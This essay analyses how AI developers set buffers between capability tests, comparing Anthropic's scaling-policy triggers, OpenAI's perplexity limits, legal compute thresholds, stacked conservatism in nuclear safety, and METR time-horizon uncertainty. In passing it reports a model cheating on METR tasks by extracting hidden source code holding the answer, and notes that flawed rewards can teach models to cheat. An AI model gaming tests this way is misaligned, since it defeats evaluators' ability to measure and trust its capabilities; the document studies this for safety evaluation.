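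Version 2, from October 2024, changed both rules. Anthropic now ran its full set of tests if a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last full assessment, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It measured these improvements in time because it had no way to express their effect in compute. The company had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

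The fourfold figure specified when to test, but not how far below the threshold a model had to be. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and asked instead for a convincing case that the model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. Its staff had to forecast informally how much the results would rise before the next round because of further training and elicitation. They also had to leave some margin in case someone stole the model or modified it through the company's fine-tuning service in the following months. Anthropic called these effects very difficult to estimate.

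The old sixfold buffer would have worked well with the new fourfold interval. A model just outside the buffer could gain fourfold in effective compute before the next tests began and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. The tests and the decision were supposed to take about a month, during which effective compute would grow by another 20% at a rate of ninefold a year. The total increase would be 4.8-fold, which is within a sixfold buffer but too large for a fourfold one.

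Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed. This is a weak reason to have no buffer, though it is a reason to distrust any particular number. When US nuclear regulators knew little about cooling accidents in 1974, they prescribed large margins. Anthropic did keep one firmly conservative rule in version 2. If it could not show that a model was far enough from a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could stop further training short of the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

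Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, removed both triggers. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already covered, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy does not quantify "significantly". Since July 2026, a report may also describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The latest regular report may therefore rest on information seven months old just before the next one comes out, and readers depend on Anthropic's judgment about whether anything since then needed a separate analysis.

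### How long a fourfold increase lasts

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes ln B / ln g years to grow by a factor of B. Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold annual growth as an illustrative baseline. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. The table adds two other cases. In the first, which is faster than the baseline, computing power grows fourfold and algorithms become six times as efficient each year. The second is the doubled pace of progress that Anthropic treats as a threshold for automated research.

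| Annual growth in effective compute | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow sixfold | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3.0× |
| 24× | 5.2 months | 6.8 months | 4.9× |
| 81× | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 9.0× |

With tests every six months, a fourfold buffer is enough at the baseline growth rate but not in the faster cases. At 81-fold growth, even a sixfold buffer would run out more than a month before the next test.

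The growth rate is uncertain, so how long a buffer will last is uncertain too. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that annual growth is between fivefold and fortyfold, and assumes that its logarithm is normally distributed. The median is then about fourteenfold. A fourfold buffer would last 6.3 months at the median rate, and from 4.5 to 10.3 months across the range. There is about a 42% chance that growth exceeds sixteenfold a year, in which case the buffer would run out within six months.

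An evaluator who used only the median would calculate a 3.8-fold buffer for six months of growth. One who wanted 95% confidence would use the upper end of the range and get the square root of 40, or 6.3. This is an example of best estimate plus uncertainty, and the result happens to be close to Anthropic's original sixfold buffer. But it depends entirely on the invented range. An upper end of 100 instead of 40 would give a tenfold buffer.

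A developer can avoid forecasting growth by testing whenever measured effective compute has risen by a set amount, as Anthropic did in version 2. This also catches rapid growth within a single training run, which an annual average would not reveal. For example, a four-month run on a constant number of processors uses a quarter of its compute in the first month, so its cumulative compute grows fourfold over the next three.

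### Growth rates that change

A forecast based on past growth assumes that the trend will continue. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Since the first models trained to reason at length appeared that September, Epoch AI has measured a gain of 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without such reasoning. A buffer of 7 points would last 14 months at the slower rate and 6 months at the faster one.

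Progress can also come in jumps. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview. The jump may not have started a faster trend, since Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was back on the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. But a buffer has to cover a jump like this whether or not the faster pace continues.

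The growth rate has two components, and computing power is the easier one to track. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year, close to the threefold increase in Anthropic's example, although the Epoch figure measures total capacity rather than the size of one training run. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because the value of an improvement can depend on the scale at which a developer uses it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 operations and 4-fold in a run of 10^25. A developer that tested this design only in small experiments would expect it to use up hardly any of a fourfold buffer, but at full scale it would use up the whole buffer. Davidson guesses that companies measure algorithmic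 progress every few months, which would keep this error small, and wants them to publish the data.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Effective compute is useful as a buffer only if it tracks what a model can do. In late 2026, two company scientists argued over a closely related measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and better predictions give a lower loss. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity", because perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.

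In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. He thinks new capabilities emerge mainly as models get better at predicting text, and he expects further transformative ones at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Because developers may not yet have tests for these capabilities, he wants them to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning.

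Unlike a capability test, measuring loss doesn't require an evaluator to imagine the dangerous task first, so a limit on loss could guard against abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Loss has not fallen at a steady rate either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI would have taken 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window from 0.7 to 0.68 at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, so tests every six months could miss it.

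Developers would also have to agree on how to measure loss. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which other companies do not have. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second appears much closer to the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the companies would still need a common set of texts that none of them had used in training.

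### What pretraining loss misses

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

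*Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists the figures he gave for four OpenAI models. Anthropic's own capability index, like Epoch AI's, combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. o1 and o3 score about the same on Epoch AI's index as they do here, and the best models on that index take about a year and a half to gain 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

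These figures also show a weakness in Anthropic's old triggers. The company defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model and planned to track it during pretraining, so the fourfold trigger would have missed most of the gain from reinforcement learning. The six-month trigger was meant to catch such gains, but OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and o3 four months later, in April 2025. On a strict reading, a developer under Anthropic's rules could have gone from o1 to o3 without a new full assessment, unless the responsible officer ordered one.

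According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift its loss figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a limit on loss would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than further pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a flaw in the reward can teach a model to cheat. Lorica mentions that developers held back by the limit could spend the time finding better training methods, then advance faster once it was lifted.

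These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan also favors several measures, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two disagree mostly about how heavily to weigh loss. For a buffer between tests, the index figures support Kaplan's view, because the evaluator needs to know how much the finished model has changed, and pretraining accounts for only part of that change. A developer could still use loss as an early warning, since it is available before reinforcement learning begins.

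### Legal thresholds as conservative screens

Some laws use training computation to decide which models need special attention. They count the actual operations, without adjusting for better algorithms. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, set its threshold at 10^26 operations.

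A threshold of this kind identifies models that need a closer look, but does not establish that they are dangerous. A conservative threshold should flag every dangerous model, even if it also flags some harmless ones. Computation suits this purpose in some ways, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a model cannot lower the figure by underperforming. However, outsiders can rarely check the figure because companies usually keep it secret.

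Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so omitting that stage does not explain the low totals. A reply in the same discussion points out that because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even so, a screening threshold of 10^26 operations is not conservative if it misses several of the year's leading models.

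In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder McCandlish says that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models if used alone, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it does not have their data, so the change would probably bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation than of its competitors'.

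Lowering the threshold would help only for a time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's baseline example, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 after ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years. If they become six times as efficient each year, the same tenfold reduction takes about 15 months. The buffer provided by a fixed legal threshold therefore shrinks as algorithms improve, and the threshold can change from conservative to optimistic. McCandlish also attributes much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on them.

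Legislators could lower the threshold on a schedule, but they would have to forecast algorithmic progress, and a very low threshold would burden many developers whose models pose little danger. They could limit that burden by requiring only a brief capability test from developers above the threshold. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's actual capabilities and the speed of AI-driven research as well as the size of a training run. A capability test could cover an efficient model that used little computation, if regulators had some way to learn that it existed.

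## What happens when conservative assumptions are stacked

An evaluator could add an elicitation margin to a model's score, assume that a well-equipped attacker will fine-tune the model, allow for progress before the next test, and compare the result with a threshold set low for safety. Each choice may be reasonable by itself, so the evaluator may not notice when together they give a figure that the model's actual capability has almost no chance of reaching.

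Bogen (1994) describes this effect, also known as "creeping safety", in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*. Suppose an analyst multiplies several independent inputs and sets each at a value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The chance that the true risk exceeds the calculated one is then less than 5%, and often much less. How much less depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each is relative to the others, and which percentile the analyst chose.

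### How quickly the percentile rises

Bogen applies this to lognormal inputs, meaning inputs whose logarithms follow a bell curve. The assumption suits quantities that can't be negative and that an expert might overestimate or underestimate by a factor of two.

Suppose an estimate is the product of k independent factors, and the logarithm of each follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so setting every factor at its 95th percentile puts the logarithm of the product 1.645kσ above its median. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of that logarithm is only σ√k. The stacked value is therefore 1.645√k standard deviations above the median, at percentile Φ(1.645√k), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its median.

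| Factors at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the truth is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 1 in 8,500 |

El-Shanawany (2014), in *Understanding Relative Risk*, gives an example with two lognormal failure probabilities. Multiplying their 95th percentiles yields 14 in a million, which is the 99th percentile of the product. The product's true 95th percentile is 3.7 in a million.

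Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, also divides the stacked result by the actual value at the intended percentile, because the result's percentile does not show how large the overshoot is. If five factors each have a 95th percentile only 10% above the median, stacking those values gives a result at the 99.99th percentile, but it is only 1.3 times the true 95th percentile.

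The overshoot is far larger in an example from the Safety Directors Forum. To estimate a worker's dose from an airborne release, an analyst multiplies several quantities, including the amount of radioactive material, the fraction released and a decontamination factor. Setting each of these three at ten times its best estimate makes the calculated dose 1,000 times the best estimate. If each best estimate is a median and each tenfold value is a 95th percentile, the true 95th percentile of the dose is 10^√3, or about 54, times the best estimate, so the stacked figure is more than 18 times too high.

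The stack would be even more extreme if "best estimate" meant the mean. The 95th percentile of a lognormal quantity is at most about 3.9 times its mean, and setting each factor to ten times its mean would put it above the 98th percentile.

Stacking matters less if one factor is much more uncertain than the others. Suppose the tenfold factor is multiplied by two others whose 95th percentiles are only 1.5 times their medians. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 22.5 times the overall median, about twice the true 95th percentile, which is 10.7 times the median. Cullen likewise found that conservatism compounded dramatically in some published analyses and only slightly in others.

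In *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, Jamali (2015) ran example calculations for an imaginary accident and found large differences between the 95th percentile and the result of setting every input at its upper bound. He writes that the two often diverge faster than expert analysts expect. The exact shape of the input distributions made little difference.

Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that an assessor who doubles the expected value of each of five independent factors gets 32 times the expected risk. This holds whatever the factors' distributions. The paper also cites a study of a dry-cleaning fluid in which three binary choices, such as whether to extrapolate from rats or mice, changed the estimated cancer risk by a factor of 35,000. Nobody could tell which combination was right, but US agencies would usually have taken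 the most pessimistic alternative each time.

### An invented AI evaluation

Suppose an evaluator measures a model's capability in a dangerous field by the longest task it can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The model can complete two-hour tasks. The evaluator must allow for capability the test missed, capability attackers could add, and progress before the next test. The evaluator is also unsure how long the tasks must be before the ability to complete them is dangerous.

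| Uncertainty | Realistic value (median) | Cautious value (5% chance of worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from better prompting and tools | × 1.5 | × 3 |
| Gain from attackers' fine-tuning | × 1.2 | × 2.4 |
| Gain before the next test | × 2 | × 4 |
| Task length at which danger begins | 40 hours | 20 hours |

With the realistic values, the model would reach 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 2 = 7.2 hours, which is 0.18 of the dangerous length. With the cautious values, it would reach 57.6 hours against a cut-off of 20 hours, a ratio of 2.88. Each cautious value is twice as severe as the realistic one, so the four together multiply the ratio by 16.

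If the four uncertainties are independent and lognormal, the 95th percentile of the ratio is only four times the median (2^√4). That is 0.72, so the model passes. The true ratio has about a 1 in 50 chance of being above 1, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being above 2.88.

This result depends heavily on the uncertainties being independent, and they could easily be correlated. A model with a lot of hidden ability may respond strongly both to better prompts and to fine-tuning. One expert may also have supplied several of the estimates and been too optimistic in all of them. If every pair of logarithms has correlation ρ, the multiplier of four becomes 2^√(4 + 12ρ). A correlation of 0.18 is enough to bring the 95th percentile up to the threshold. If the correlation is perfect, the stacked figure is the 95th percentile.

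If fine-tuning teaches a model to do what a better prompt would have achieved, separate allowances for the two count the same gain twice and make the estimate too high. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar overlap between larger token budgets and repeated submissions. If the elicitation margin already includes everything attackers could add, the evaluator should leave out the separate allowance for attackers.

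| Relation between the uncertainties | Ratio with all cautious values | 95th percentile of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.88 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of 0.3 between each pair | 2.88 | 1.22 |
| Perfectly correlated | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Independent, with attackers' gain already in the elicitation margin | 1.20 | 0.50 |

Evaluators could easily confuse correlation with double counting, because in both cases the models that gain most from prompting also gain most from fine-tuning. They can tell the two apart by applying both methods to the same model. If the second adds nothing after the first, one allowance covers both.

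Many capability tests report the percentage of tasks solved, which cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a model's realistic score is 40% with central allowances for the three gains, and taking any one gain at its 95th percentile instead would double the odds of success. Stacking all three doubles the odds of 2 to 3 three times, which gives a score of 84%. The combined 95th percentile is 69%. The two methods now differ by 15 points instead of by a large multiple, but they would still disagree about whether the model crosses any threshold between 69% and 84%. If the realistic score is 90%, stacking gives about 99% and the combined 95th percentile is about 97%. This gap is small mainly because the test is too easy to show how much more the model could do.

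### What over-caution has done at nuclear sites

The Safety Directors Forum describes a plant where analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp. The operator installed a gamma interlock, a device meant to keep a door shut when the radiation beyond it was high. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working, but the dose rate was too low to trip it or to be of real concern. The forum says such an event can bring the whole safety case process into disrepute.

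At another site, specialists spent four weeks studying whether packages of self-heating material would release radioactivity if the ventilation failed. They replied that they could not prove a release was impossible. The safety assessors therefore assumed that one would happen, and after several more weeks they concluded that the store needed an extra fan with its own electricity supply and a backup generator. Someone then went back to the specialists and learned that they had not modeled heat loss by conduction and had let the temperature rise almost indefinitely. A fuller analysis showed that no release could reasonably occur.

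Over-caution can also create a hazard. Designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. The tank became too cold, so the operators shut off two coils. Nobody seems to have considered that a disused coil might leak and fill with the liquid, which would then flow out past the shielding when someone reopened the coil. A periodic safety review found the problem before anyone received an unusual dose. In another case, planners wanted a robot to move packages out of a store because they had based the expected dose on the most radioactive package. When they looked at the full range of packages, they found that workers could safely do the job by hand, which improved the store's security much sooner.

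Stacking can also distort comparisons between risks, though this is less visible. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that if assessors exaggerated every risk equally, regulators could still rank them. In practice the exaggeration varies between agencies and substances, so regulators may tighten controls on a small risk while tolerating a larger one. Nichols and Zeckhauser think this may leave the public less safe overall. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* is less definite, stating that conservatism protects people under some reasonable assumptions but not under others. Aven (2016) concludes that risk assessments should use best judgments instead, so that people can compare their options meaningfully.

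El-Shanawany shows how conservative assumptions can hide a danger. Two independent barriers protect a plant, and each has a realistic failure probability of 1 in 1,000. A cautious analyst assumes 1 in 100 for each. One barrier is out of service for maintenance 12 hours a year. Those hours contribute 12% of the annual risk in the cautious model but 58% in the realistic one, because losing a more reliable barrier raises the risk by a larger factor. The cautious analyst overestimates the total risk but would see much less reason to take care during maintenance. An AI developer that assumed all its safeguards were weak would likewise underestimate the relative increase in risk from switching one off.

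The size of the bias is often unknown as well. In *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*, Siu, Coyne and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined fire risk at US reactors as estimated by probabilistic risk assessments, which calculate how often accidents should happen. In applications covering 20 reactors, fire accounted on average for about 70% of the estimated frequency of core damage. The team judged that the fire analyses were probably conservative but could not confidently say by how much. An operator using such figures can't be sure whether fire deserves most of its attention.

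### Using one or two conservative inputs

Jamali's remedy is to use upper bounds for only one or two inputs and mean values for the rest. He finds the result comparable to the true 95th percentile. The Safety Directors Forum, which quotes this advice from a bulletin he wrote for a US government agency in 2014, recommends two conservative inputs because some calculations have only a few inputs.

In the forum's example, each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median, so its mean is about 2.7 times the median.

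| Inputs at the 95th percentile | Inputs at the mean | Dose, as a multiple of the median | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 266 | 98.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 71 | 96.1% |
| 0 | 3 | 19 | 88.7% |

One conservative input is enough here because the means are already well above the medians. In the AI example the uncertainties are narrower and each mean is only 9% above its median, so one conservative input would reach just the 87th percentile. Using two, such as a threefold elicitation gain and the 20-hour cut-off, gives a task length of 17 hours and reaches the 97th percentile. The forum's choice of two is therefore the safer general rule, but it still assumes the inputs are independent. At a correlation of 0.3, the true 95th percentile is above the threshold, and a model that should fail would pass.

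Evaluators do not always need this remedy. The IAEA considers a simple conservative analysis appropriate when a plant is far from its limits, since it saves effort. The forum recommends some conservatism for convenience, such as treating every sealed radioactive source in a store as if it were the strongest. The analyst should record any such simplification, because a later change may turn a harmless one into the reason a plant fails the analysis, and by then nobody may remember it.

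### The case for keeping the surplus

Defenders of conservative assumptions reply that the surplus covers whatever the analyst has left out. In the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, one member of a scientific committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency makes this argument on behalf of several colleagues. Unsuspected routes of exposure, or chemicals that reinforce each other, seem more likely to raise a risk than to lower it, although the opposite is possible. The argument is stronger for AI capabilities because users can ignore a new prompting method that makes a model worse and adopt one that makes it better, so discoveries after the test will mostly raise the estimate.

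The same appendix disputes part of the arithmetic. If a skewed distribution is wide enough, its mean can exceed its 95th percentile. Stacking 95th percentiles would then underestimate the expected risk, and each extra factor would make the underestimate worse. This is correct, but for lognormal factors it requires a 95th percentile more than about 220 times the median. In the forum's example, the 95th percentile is only ten times the median, and the stacked dose is still 53 times the expected one. The objection is a bigger problem for Jamali's remedy, because an analyst can't calculate a mean without first estimating the unlikely high values, a step the remedy seems to make unnecessary.

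The surplus may not cover what an analysis omits. Mesmous and Kowalski, staff at Canada's nuclear regulator, describe a licensing practice that sets plant conditions at their limits and assumes that this offsets errors in the computer models, but they are not certain that it does. El-Shanawany calls the general assumption that conservatism covers omissions demonstrably untrue. He counts at least three severe accidents in about 15,000 years of reactor operation, or one per 5,000 years, and takes this as a strong sign that risk models omit important causes, though he accepts that designs have improved since. He worries that conservative figures for the known causes make people less likely to look for the missing ones.

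A single event can change whether analyses look conservative. When Siu and colleagues compared the fire analyses with operating experience, the analyses looked conservative only if they left out the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. When they included it, the average estimate from experience was slightly higher than the average from the analyses. They thought leaving it out was closer to the truth, because plants have made many changes to their fire protection since then, but they were uneasy about discarding the most serious fire on record.

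In the AI example, the stacked ratio is four times the combined 95th percentile, if the uncertainties are independent. That surplus would cover one omitted factor of four or two omitted factors of two, but not three factors of two. Real omissions can be larger, such as the scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on a hacking test from 5% to 71%, a factor of 14. Some omissions also change which outcomes are possible, rather than how large they are. The forum's examples are a radioactive liquid active enough to heat itself, which allows accidents that the analyst never considered, and a tsunami slightly higher than the wall built to stop it.

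The forum has also seen operators cite the same conservatism in response to one unexpected problem after another, until it was used up and the safety case had become optimistic. An AI developer could do the same with a fourfold surplus, citing it to excuse first a small token budget, then a weak scaffold, and then a delayed retest. If each shortcut hides a twofold gain, the first two use up the whole surplus.

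## Realistic capability estimates with explicit uncertainty

The uncertainty that the range around a best estimate has to cover depends on the claim. Simple statistics are enough for a claim about one set of test questions, but a claim about harm in the world also requires judgments about attackers and the damage they could do.

### Error bars on one benchmark

Suppose a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random, unrelated sample of those the evaluator could have asked. The standard error of the score is then

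SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 40 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 30% to 50%.

Benchmark questions are often related. Several may concern the same document or the same computer network, and a model that gets one right will probably get the others right too. To correct for this, the evaluator counts the correct answers in each group of related questions and subtracts the number expected at the model's overall rate:

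SE = √(sum over all groups of (correct − expected)²) / n

If the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, a model that scores 40% averages two right answers per group. Suppose it gets all five right in four groups, four right in three groups, two right in four groups and none in the other nine. The squared differences from two add up to 84, so the standard error is √84/100, or 9.2 points, and the interval widens to between 22% and 58%.

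This correction can change whether a model passes. The hypothetical model that solved 40 of 100 tasks passed the BEPU comparison because its upper limit, calculated by assuming the tasks were unrelated, was 57.5, below the threshold of 60. With the corrected standard error of 9.2, the upper limit is 63.2 and the model fails.

Running the same tasks again reduces the uncertainty in a capability estimate only modestly, because most of it comes from which tasks are in the test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, running every task six times instead of once reduces the standard error by only 15%.

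### METR's time horizon

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions are. METR therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can work alone, and models usually take much less time than people on the tasks they can complete.

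The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid professionals to attempt most of them and averaged their successful times. For the others it used estimates. Each model tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about 1.2 hours.

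METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test by resampling the old one. In each round, it picks families of similar tasks at random, allowing repeats, then picks tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It then fits the curve again and records the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Picking whole families accounts for the correlation between results on related tasks, as the corrected standard error does.

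| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |

The first three rows come from METR (2026) and predate its correction of a fitting error that had raised some recent estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6. The intervals widen as fewer tasks remain that models cannot do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had usable human completion times for just five of those. The upper end of the interval, which is the end that matters for a threshold, therefore has the least data behind it.

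Claude Mythos Preview exceeded what METR's test could measure. When METR added an early version of the model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reports the estimate as "at least 16 hours" and notes that only five tasks are that long. Evaluators can use a lower bound like this to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it is below one.

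In June a different problem arose with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 |
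| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The usual rule can understate risk, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgment was reasonable, but no calculated upper limit supported it.

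METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, going from the estimate for Opus 4.6 to the upper end of its interval would take about nine months.

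Forecasters can check a stated range afterwards. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she thought the 24-hour estimate was much too low. A working week of 40 hours would be close to her 80th percentile, so the range held up better than the central figure.

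### What else moves the time horizon

METR's interval accounts for random variation in which tasks are drawn from the same source. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though most of the new estimates stayed within the old intervals.

The interval does not account for uncertainty from METR's analysis choices. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Using only the private tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Errors in the human times might have inflated the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction.

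In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change made the model look strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently. Without them, the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

Most of these corrections lower the estimate, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found one that raises it. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed when it estimates how long the task takes, although their failures suggest that it takes longer than the successful times indicate. Counting them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. In the same analysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in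 either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the pace of progress is better established than any one model's time horizon.

The kind of task can matter more than any of this. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied a similar method to a different benchmark and estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Resampling software tasks cannot reveal differences like these, so an evaluator can't assume that the horizon and its interval apply to laboratory biology.

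### Capability indices and Lewis's objection

Using many benchmarks at once makes an estimate less dependent on any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed a method for doing this, because most benchmarks become too easy too quickly to show long-run trends. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this equation:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and α, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model scores 88% when its capability is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below. Fitting C, D and α to all the published scores makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

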